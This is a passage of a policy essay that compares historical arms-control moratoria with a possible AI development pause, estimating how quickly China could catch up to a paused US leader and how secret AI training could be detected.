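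At first the Soviet Union seemed to respond. It had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, as Britain and the United States wanted. In August the Soviet Union and the United States presented identical drafts. According to Bidgood and Revill, the two governments considerably weakened the original British text and were more interested in their nuclear negotiations than in the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, almost two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and included no inspections.

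The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes set up by the government in the early 1970s, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

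This is the clearest case of exploitation among the five, because the Soviet Union developed biological weapons even though the United States had given them up and the Soviet Union had promised to do the same. How much it gained is less clear. The American government had concluded that its nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and the Soviet government could not threaten anyone with an arsenal it denied having. Even so, the programme put the Soviet Union's own citizens at risk and would have been extremely dangerous in a war.

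The security dilemma may partly explain what the Soviet Union did. Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, later said in an interview that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. If so, the generals may have thought they were keeping up with a secret American programme, although none existed. This explanation is also a convenient excuse for the Soviet military.

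### What separates the cases

The cases look like this beside the test moratorium:

| Case | Who held back first | Position | What the other side could check | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Soviet Union, then all three | Soviet Union behind | Most atmospheric tests, few small underground ones | Mutual halt, then open Soviet resumption | Almost three years |
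| Atmospheric pledge, 1963 | United States | Ahead in most warheads | Most atmospheric tests | Treaty | Eight weeks |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Soviet Union | Disputed | Larger tests; Moscow offered inspections | United States kept testing | No matching halt in 18 months |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | United States | Ahead | Ships and silos, but not warhead stores | Similar Soviet cuts | Eight days |
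| Test halts, 1991–92 | Soviet Union | Behind | Most tests | American halt by law | One year |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Unclear | Very little in the Soviet Union | Treaty, then secret expansion | Treaty in 29 months, admission 20 years later |

Being ahead or behind does not explain whether a country's restraint was returned. The Soviet Union matched American restraint in 1963 and 1991, when the United States was ahead, and the United States matched the weaker Soviet Union's restraint in 1992. The ability to verify compliance does not explain it by itself either. Gorbachev matched Bush's withdrawals although neither side could count the other's warheads, and Reagan turned Gorbachev down even after Gorbachev offered to allow inspectors.

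Whether the other side still wanted what it would have to give up explains the outcomes better. In 1963 Khrushchev could move his tests underground, and by 1991 both governments had weapons they were glad to be rid of. In 1985, by contrast, Reagan wanted to finish a new generation of weapons, and in 1961 Soviet designers had ideas they were eager to try. Bidgood and Revill similarly suggest that one-sided restraint has a better chance when weapons development has levelled off.

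Verification matters most when the other side wants to continue, because it affects whether that side does so openly or secretly. The United States had no reason to hide its tests in 1985, since it had promised nothing. The Soviet Union could not have hidden the large explosions it wanted in 1961, so it ended the moratorium openly. It could hide its biological laboratories, and it kept that programme secret for most of two decades. The biological programme is the only one of the six cases in which a government wanted to continue and could do so on a large scale without others being sure.

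Osgood's theory fits the summer of 1963 best, although Khrushchev's quarrel with China may have mattered as much as Kennedy's gesture. The withdrawals of 1991 followed the theory's method but are a weak test of it, because the two sides were no longer Cold War enemies. The security dilemma explains why Washington distrusted Gorbachev in 1985 and perhaps why Soviet generals distrusted Nixon. It explains less about Reagan's decision to continue testing, which was driven at least as much by the weapons he wanted as by fear of being cheated.

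This explanation comes from six cases whose outcomes were already known, so we would expect it to fit them. The reasoning may also be circular, since part of the evidence that a government wanted to stop is that it stopped. Domestic politics could have changed several results. A different Congress might have let American tests continue in 1992, and without the August coup Bush might not have acted when he did. The cases also aren't independent. American officials judged Gorbachev's halt partly by what Khrushchev had done, and the Soviet test halt of 1991 was part of the reply to Bush's withdrawals.

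A longer list of cases would probably include more failures, because people remember the initiatives that led somewhere. In 2019, for example, Russia declared that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles first. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, says this moratorium failed mostly because nobody reciprocated, though he thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe for a while.

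Successful cheating is even harder to count because it stays hidden. When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, Nixon's renunciation looked like a triumph because the United States had given up a whole class of weapons and its main rival had signed a treaty to do the same. The Soviet program that violated the treaty might still be secret if Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived.

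## How long would a lagging AI developer need to catch a paused leader?

If American companies stopped building stronger models while Chinese companies carried on, the American lead would shrink without anyone breaking a promise. How long the lead lasted would depend on its size when the Americans stopped and on how fast Chinese developers could go with nobody ahead of them to learn from. Researchers have measured the size of the lead many times, but they know much less about how fast Chinese developers could go under those conditions.

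### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates from 2026 range from almost no gap to most of a year. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. But in May, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) that this model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had examined.

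These figures conflict less than they seem to, because scores are close together on tests that are easy for the best models. On one mathematics test in the CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 percent of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On CAISI's own private programming test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. An average over easy tests can therefore show a gap of a few percent between models that differ widely on hard ones.

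To convert test scores into a lag in months, CAISI used results from tests of different difficulty to estimate one overall ability level for each of 35 models. It then checked when American models had reached DeepSeek V4's level. The nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 was 460 points above DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

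DeepSeek's own published results made the same model look only about two months behind. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used private questions. That makes its estimate harder to distort than one based on tests a developer picked for itself.

The gap also varies by subject. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 percent in an assessment of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. By October, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download,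 was about six or seven months behind the best closed models in this field, according to *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the Chinese model had reached the level of one American proprietary model within 93 days. But the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index, so 93 days is not China's lag behind the leader. The leaders were also improving. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's capability index, above what the earlier trend predicted.

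In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. That range fits CAISI's estimate and Epoch's figure for hacking, and it is probably the best available estimate for late 2026.

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. A company that paused would stay at the level of its best internal model, which may be stronger than anything it sells. For example, OpenAI cancelled a release in September because of safety concerns. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much unreleased models add to the lead.

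The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, puts the compute ratio at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. Epoch's trade data show a similar ratio, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

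But those data show where chips are, not who uses them. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad that they could not buy at home. Other chips entered China illegally. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Chinese developers have therefore had more compute than a count of chips in China would show.

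### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

A gap of eight months means that today's best Chinese model is about as good as the best American model was eight months ago. Catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it equals the gap only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. The follower might be faster because it has more compute than the leader had then, or slower because the paused leader is no longer producing anything new for it to copy.

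tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this objection to the usual estimates. They ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, and divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The homegrown part rests on domestic compute, talent and data. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation (training on a stronger model's answers), espionage, researchers who return from American laboratories, and the help that American models give Chinese engineers in their work.

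Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned a similar division into a formula. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mainly examines how long a mutual agreement could last, but its model also covers a leader that halts alone. In the simplest version, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount, *a*, each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the remaining distance.

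If D is the distance in capability when the leader halts, the follower starts out at a speed of a + δD. As D shrinks, there is less left to copy, and the follower slows towards the speed of its own research. Let u stand for δD/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time T* is then

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader before the halt, the original lead in months was D/(a + δD). Dividing the catch-up time by that lead gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is close to 1 when the follower copies very little, and grows as it copies more.

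Suppose the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve. The ratio is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion must have supplied 3.9 parts in 4.9 of the follower's progress before the halt, or about 80 percent. The share δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 13 percent of the remaining distance each month. If the follower was covering one unit of distance a month before the halt, it started six units behind, and the formula gives the following course:

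| Months after the halt | Units still to cover | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. A leader that paused for nine months would still be ahead, but its lead might be too small to matter.

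The catch-up time of about twelve months is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which also proposed a lead of four to eight months. Gan worked backwards from these figures to the share of Chinese progress that diffusion would have to supply, which is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. By the same calculation, a follower six months behind would need a little over eight months to catch up if diffusion supplied half of its progress, and six months if it supplied none.

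The answer depends heavily on how much Chinese developers copy from American ones, which nobody has measured. In a commentary, mtslive suggested estimating what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. mtslive also argued that Chinese progress depends on American progress, but called this speculation and noted that Chinese laboratories have pioneered several techniques that American ones now use.

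The paper also has a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as compute grows and as AI does more of the work. Gan fitted this version to the same six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time. Diffusion again supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start, although it closes a smaller share of the distance each month (10.6 percent). The main inputs are again assumptions: compute doubles every six months, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, and at full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

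Gan's growth assumption matters less than some of the others. Epoch found that additions to the world's AI computing capacity were doubling about every nine months, which is slower than Gan's growth rate. But halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens catch-up by only 1.3 months in the model.

The 1958 test moratorium protected the American lead by stopping Soviet test explosions as well as American ones, so Soviet designers could not try out new weapons. A one-sided AI pause, by contrast, would leave Chinese developers free to keep running experiments, and would slow them only by ending the supply of new American work to copy. That would slow them considerably if most of their progress comes from copying, but hardly at all if they rely mostly on their own research.

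### How far could the leader slow down?

Under Gan's rule, a leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. The follower may be moving much faster than that when the slowdown begins because it is also copying the leader, but copying adds less speed as the gap narrows. If the leader moves any slower, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first.

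In the example with a six-month lead, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's normal speed. A leader that slowed to half its normal speed would therefore stay ahead, but its lead would shrink to a little over a third of its original size and settle there. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months, compared with twelve if the leader had stopped without slowing down first.

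In the fuller version, the leader spends half its compute on making models more capable when it runs at full speed. Gan calculates that it could cut this share to about 0.86 percent of its compute without being overtaken. The minimum is so low because the follower's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, the leader can match that pace with less than 2 percent of its usual research compute. If the leader cut the share to 0.5 percent of its total compute, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

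Current proposals are far less drastic. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers, with independent auditors verifying how they use it. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the runaway phase in which AI improves itself, by about a year. That cap is 17 times Gan's minimum, so it looks safe against overtaking, but the margin is much thinner if Chinese research is stronger than Gan assumed.

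### Forethought's case for pacing

Parrack assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and considers the problem from the perspective of American national security. He argues that America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. A country with far more compute can accept losing some of its research lead because it can regain it.

The central step is converting a compute advantage into research speed. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but in both countries it is divided among several companies. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to wait for the results of other work. He therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about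 1.9 times the research speed when both sides have equally good models. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan likewise assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

By this estimate, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research with about 29 percent of its own research compute and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that it could instead use twice as much compute for research as China does and extend its lead. Twice the compute would make its research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's own, but this comparison leaves out copying. By Gan's formula, the lead would grow only if diffusion supplied less than about 29 percent of Chinese progress. If diffusion supplied 80 percent, the lead would shrink until it stabilized at about a tenth of its original size.

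Parrack's figures also imply a shorter catch-up time than Gan's. If the American laboratory works 1.9 times as fast, the Chinese laboratory does its own research at about 53 percent of the American speed, rather than 13 percent. Gan tried versions in which the follower stays six months behind but does more of its own research. The follower catches up in 9.1 months at 27 percent of the leader's speed, in 7.6 months at 42 percent, and in six months at 71 percent, where it does no copying. Parrack's 53 percent would therefore mean about seven months. The national ratio of nine to one would instead give 33 percent and a catch-up time of between eight and nine months.

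Compute alone would explain Gan's 13 percent only if the leader had nearly 60 times as much as the follower. Chinese researchers might get less out of each chip, but they have produced strong models with limited compute, so a difference that large is doubtful. A follower would therefore more plausibly take seven to nine months than twelve to close a six-month lead. If the same proportions held, a nine-month lead would take between ten and thirteen months to close. In either case, the United States would probably still be ahead after a six-month pause, but might not be after a year.

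If the follower's own research runs at 53 percent of the leader's full speed, the same correction raises the minimum share of compute for research in Larsen and Dean's proposal from 0.86 percent to about 14 percent. Their 15 percent cap would then barely keep the leader in front.

A leader that fell behind during a pause could catch up. A laboratory that ended a pause three months behind, but worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival, would catch up in a little over three months. In Gan's main simulation, a leader that waits for three years loses its lead but still reaches the final level of capability first, because its compute has kept growing and the follower's own research is slow. Both results are optimistic. The simulation relies on the doubtful 13 percent figure, and Parrack's speed advantage applies when the two sides have equally good models, but a rival that had moved ahead would have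 better AI to help with its research.

Parrack has two further arguments that do not depend on research speed. One is that haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier pace might be as fast overall. This is plausible for OpenAI, but one company's experience does not show that the whole industry could slow its pace without losing time.

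His other argument is that the United States could run far more AI even if Chinese models were just as good. If China spent half its compute on research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units of compute left for other uses and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. Each additional American laboratory that matched China's research spending would lower the ratio slightly. This would be a great advantage if the models were equal, but it would offer less protection if the Chinese models were clearly better, since many copies of a weaker model may be unable to do what a stronger one can.

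### If China pools its compute

Parrack considers the objection that China might combine its compute in a single project while American companies stayed separate. The effect depends on how divided Chinese compute is now. If the Chinese laboratory in the comparison has less than about 29 percent of the national total, a project combining all Chinese compute would be larger than the leading American laboratory. This would eliminate the American advantage in research speed, although the United States as a whole would still have nine times as much compute as China.

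The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, and a law that imposed a pause might make that easier by letting the government decide who may train which models. China would also find pooling difficult because its companies own different kinds of chips in different places, and their engineers have worked as competitors. Under the square-root rule, combining three equal laboratories would make research about 1.7 times as fast at best, and the gain would be smaller if the project was badly organised. Still, a long American pause would give China the time and a strong reason to try.

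Money also limits what China can do. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, were short of both compute and capital. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Pooling would let China use its existing chips better, but it would not provide the money for many more.

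### What chip controls could add

The size of the American compute advantage depends partly on export controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips abroad, which restricts China's remote access to advanced compute (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). A developer that loses access to a rented data centre loses that capacity at once, whereas under a sales ban it would keep the chips it already has.

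It is too early to know how much the rule will slow Chinese research. If the rule halved the speed of Chinese developers' own work, the catch-up time in the earlier example would rise from twelve months to about sixteen, according to Gan's simple formula.

Forecasts made in November of the gap between the models are fairly modest. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which is only the upper end of Wang's estimate of the present gap. Tao's (2026) article in the state newspaper Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a report by the American broadcaster CNBC that the gap could widen through 2027. The Chinese analysts in the article accept that tighter controls could partly limit access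 to advanced compute. They also expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

The controls may not last or may not work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two directions for American policy, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, but considers a middle path more likely. Washington might also give up the controls in negotiations over a mutual pause. In Anthropic's more pessimistic scenario for 2028, the United States fails to close the loopholes and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, but its reasoning is consistent with Gan's model. In that model, a follower with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months without copying anything, because it has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

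China would need years to get that far, since it would have to acquire, house and power the chips. Failing controls would therefore do little to shorten the catch-up time in a pause of a few months. They would be much more dangerous in a pause of several years, or if the United States had let the controls weaken for some time before pausing.

### Copying and theft

Distillation could continue during a pause, because companies would still sell access to their existing models. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is easier to prevent than most other forms of borrowing. In Gan's fuller version, if the rate of diffusion halves when the leader halts, catching up takes 14.9 months rather than 12. If the follower's own research slows by a quarter instead, it takes 13.5 months.

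A paused company would also have to decide what to do with models it had finished but not released. If the pause covered only training, the company could still sell access to them. That would bring in revenue, but it would also give competitors something new to distil, so diffusion would continue almost as if the leader were still advancing.

Theft of a model's weights would be far worse for the leader than distillation. Gan's formula treats copying as gradual, but a thief could close the whole gap in one step, and the follower's next improvement would then put it ahead. Parrack accepts that the American lead is unreliable while such theft is possible. He writes that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help.

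He counts this as a reason for pacing, which would give the laboratories time to improve their security. That helps only if they use the time to do so and their models have not already been stolen. A thief would still need compute to run and improve the stolen model, so the American advantage in chips would keep some of its value. A leader still developing AI could use that advantage to pull ahead again, but a paused leader would first have to discover the theft and restart.

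## Could secret AI development, or preparation for it, be detected?

If only the United States paused, China could continue openly, but under a mutual pause each government would have to judge whether the other had stopped. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The remark appears in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on how to check what AI chips are doing. With better checks, Vance could judge how worried to be, though some worry would remain.

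*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing work each side declares is real and permitted, and that neither side has left any work undeclared, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught.

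### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to see. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. It also needs cooling equipment and a strong grid connection. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, but an intelligence agency could still examine them one at a time. Smaller sites are harder to pick out, because between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and so do many hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses.

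Chip stocks are harder to detect because satellite images cannot show how many chips are inside a building. But only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so their production and sales records allow a fair estimate of the total. Those records are less useful for locating particular chips, as the smuggling through Malaysia showed.

A training run inside a known data centre is very hard to detect from outside. The chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays within the building. Outsiders might notice high power use, but running AI models for customers can cause that too.

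Further training of a finished model, and heavy use of it, are even harder to recognise. Developers often improve a model after its main training run. They can also get better answers by letting it compute for longer, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that this can add new capabilities without any new training. An observer would need to know what the chips were working on, not just that they were in use.

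Research on algorithms, the methods developers use to build and train models, is the least visible of all because it consists largely of ideas, computer code and small experiments.

An AI training run sends no signal that can be detected from a distance, but its largest inputs can be seen long before it begins. In 1961, distant instruments could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere but not the preparation for it. The United States therefore knew at once that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, but it might not learn that China had resumed training until a new model appeared.

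Seeing the inputs would not reveal what China meant to do with them, and other preparations, such as collecting training data, would leave little trace. An agreement could limit new chips and data centres, which would make construction more informative because any large excess would itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues mention such limits as a costly option.

### The main methods

The United Nations (2025) lists four ways to verify what AI developers do: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. A mutual pause would need a longer list, roughly in this order:

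| Method | What it can show | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | How many chips each owner has, and where | Moderate | Manual counts could start now |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large buildings, cooling and electricity use | Low | Ready |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration or is switched off | Moderate to high | Ready if governments grant access |
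| Checks on computation | Whether chips do only the declared work | High without safeguards | Mostly under development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Low to moderate | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work inside a known company | High | Precedents in other industries |

### Counting chips and watching buildings

Each government would begin by declaring the AI chips on its territory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting there. Tracking chips also works better as developers learn to spread one training run over several smaller sites, some of which a list of large buildings would miss.

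In the simplest form of monitoring, inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This needs no new technology. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world. Each chip would sign its responses with a secret key, but current chips may not protect such keys well enough against a government.

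*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that would record chips from the factory to the final user. Governments might accept this more easily than checks on how they use their chips. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A chip register that began tomorrow would start from an uncertain total because so many chips are already in circulation. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and nobody outside China knows how many have reached the country illegally. The uncertainty would matter more for China than for the United States, because the same number of missing chips would be a larger share of China's stock.

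Satellites and power monitoring can help find what a country leaves out of its declarations. A government can photograph another country's data centres from space without permission. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods can show the broad pattern of a country's investment in compute and power. An undeclared building with 10 megawatts of cooling would at least call for an explanation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right, because the images don't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

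### Inside the data centre

Inspectors on site can easily confirm that machines are switched off, but they would find it much harder to confirm that running machines are doing only what the agreement allows. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post written in December, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The author claims no expertise, but the conclusion follows from the limits on what inspectors can see.

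Shutting down data centres would be far more drastic than the pause in most proposals. It would cut off paying customers and stop much safety research.

Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise that limits the connections between chips. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a user's question requires sending only a little text in and out. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not combine efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. However, it would do little to prevent small experiments, because 128 chips are enough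 to run them.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who could read company records, question employees and examine the hardware, and compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The argument is less persuasive for data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

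Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites without an invitation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a legal precedent, since it lets any member country demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, which may not refuse. No country has ever used this right, so it remains untested in practice.

### Checking what the chips compute

Most technical research aims to let data centres keep running while proving that they are not training forbidden models. In the basic scheme, the owner declares what every chip did, and inspectors check that the declared work is genuine and accounts for nearly all the available chip time.

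A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of that time, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips over several months as large-scale use. A 5 percent error would therefore be tolerable at a small site but too large at one this size.

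Inspectors could test the declared work by repeating random pieces of the computation on chips they trusted and comparing the results. Devices on the network could record samples of the data passing between chips. Sensors could compare the chips' power use and temperature with what the declared work should require. The chips could also sign a record of everything they ran, which would provide the most complete evidence.

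Relying on the chips is also the hardest option. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips avoid that expense, and engineers could add them to existing data centres.

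It is uncertain how soon any of this could work. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought that devices outside the chips might need only several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure processor that could sit beside an existing chip would take less than two years to design and test, but most of the other methods in their report needed years of research.

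Those forecasts depended on an effort that has barely begun. In August, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The research field is active but tiny compared with the industry it would have to monitor.

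Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's chips to do the checking, but researchers have made some progress on this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes one design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The two sides would need to trust only simple analogue parts that both can inspect. They would repeat the computations on separate equipment and compare the results. A related text, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets a sensible standard for such a system: any cheating should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

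Zero-knowledge proofs would be a more elegant solution. They show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove that a training run had followed the rules while keeping the model, data and code secret. However, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent studies describe the method as promising but impractical for the largest models.

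### What people could reveal

A secret project also needs people, and some of them might report it. Whistleblower programmes are cheap, require no new technology and could expose every kind of violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to informants and their families might encourage people in authoritarian countries to report violations.

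Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows interviews with staff at inspected sites. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

Insiders might expose a secret project, but nobody can predict whether or when they will. A small, loyal team might keep a secret for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme had run for most of two decades before Pasechnik defected, and an AI pause might end long before a comparable witness appeared.

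Evaluators embedded in an AI company could see its research, question its staff and read its records, so they would not have to wait for a witness to come forward. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, with auditors from an international body. AI programs could help these auditors by reading all of a company's code and reporting only possible violations, though someone would have to make sure that nobody had deceived or tampered with the programs.

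Giving outside evaluators standing access to Anthropic, as Amodei has promised, would be a useful trial, but it would not solve the problem of verification between countries. Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators chosen by an American company or the US government. It would want its own inspectors, or an international body it trusted, and Washington would want the same in China. Embedded evaluators also see only the organisations that admit them, so they could make it hard for a known company to cheat but would not help find a secret government laboratory.

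### Compute thresholds

Many proposals limit the compute used to train a model, because inspectors cannot measure its capabilities before it exists. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulators often suggest starting stricter rules at 10^25 operations. Such a limit is objective, and inspectors can apply it during a run. Tests of a finished model come too late and may miss dangers nobody has thought of. However, regulators currently depend on developers to report their own figures, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

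A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability, the threshold must also fall by half to keep developers from training models with that ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than its predecessors.

This would keep the threshold in line with the methods the panel knew about, but would not account for methods that a secret project had discovered and kept to itself. As the permitted amount fell, inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller data centres.

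### Research on algorithms

Algorithm research is the hardest activity to monitor during a pause. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. A threshold of 10^25 operations is 10,000 times as high. At the power use given in *How to Catch a GPU*, eight chips would draw about eight kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

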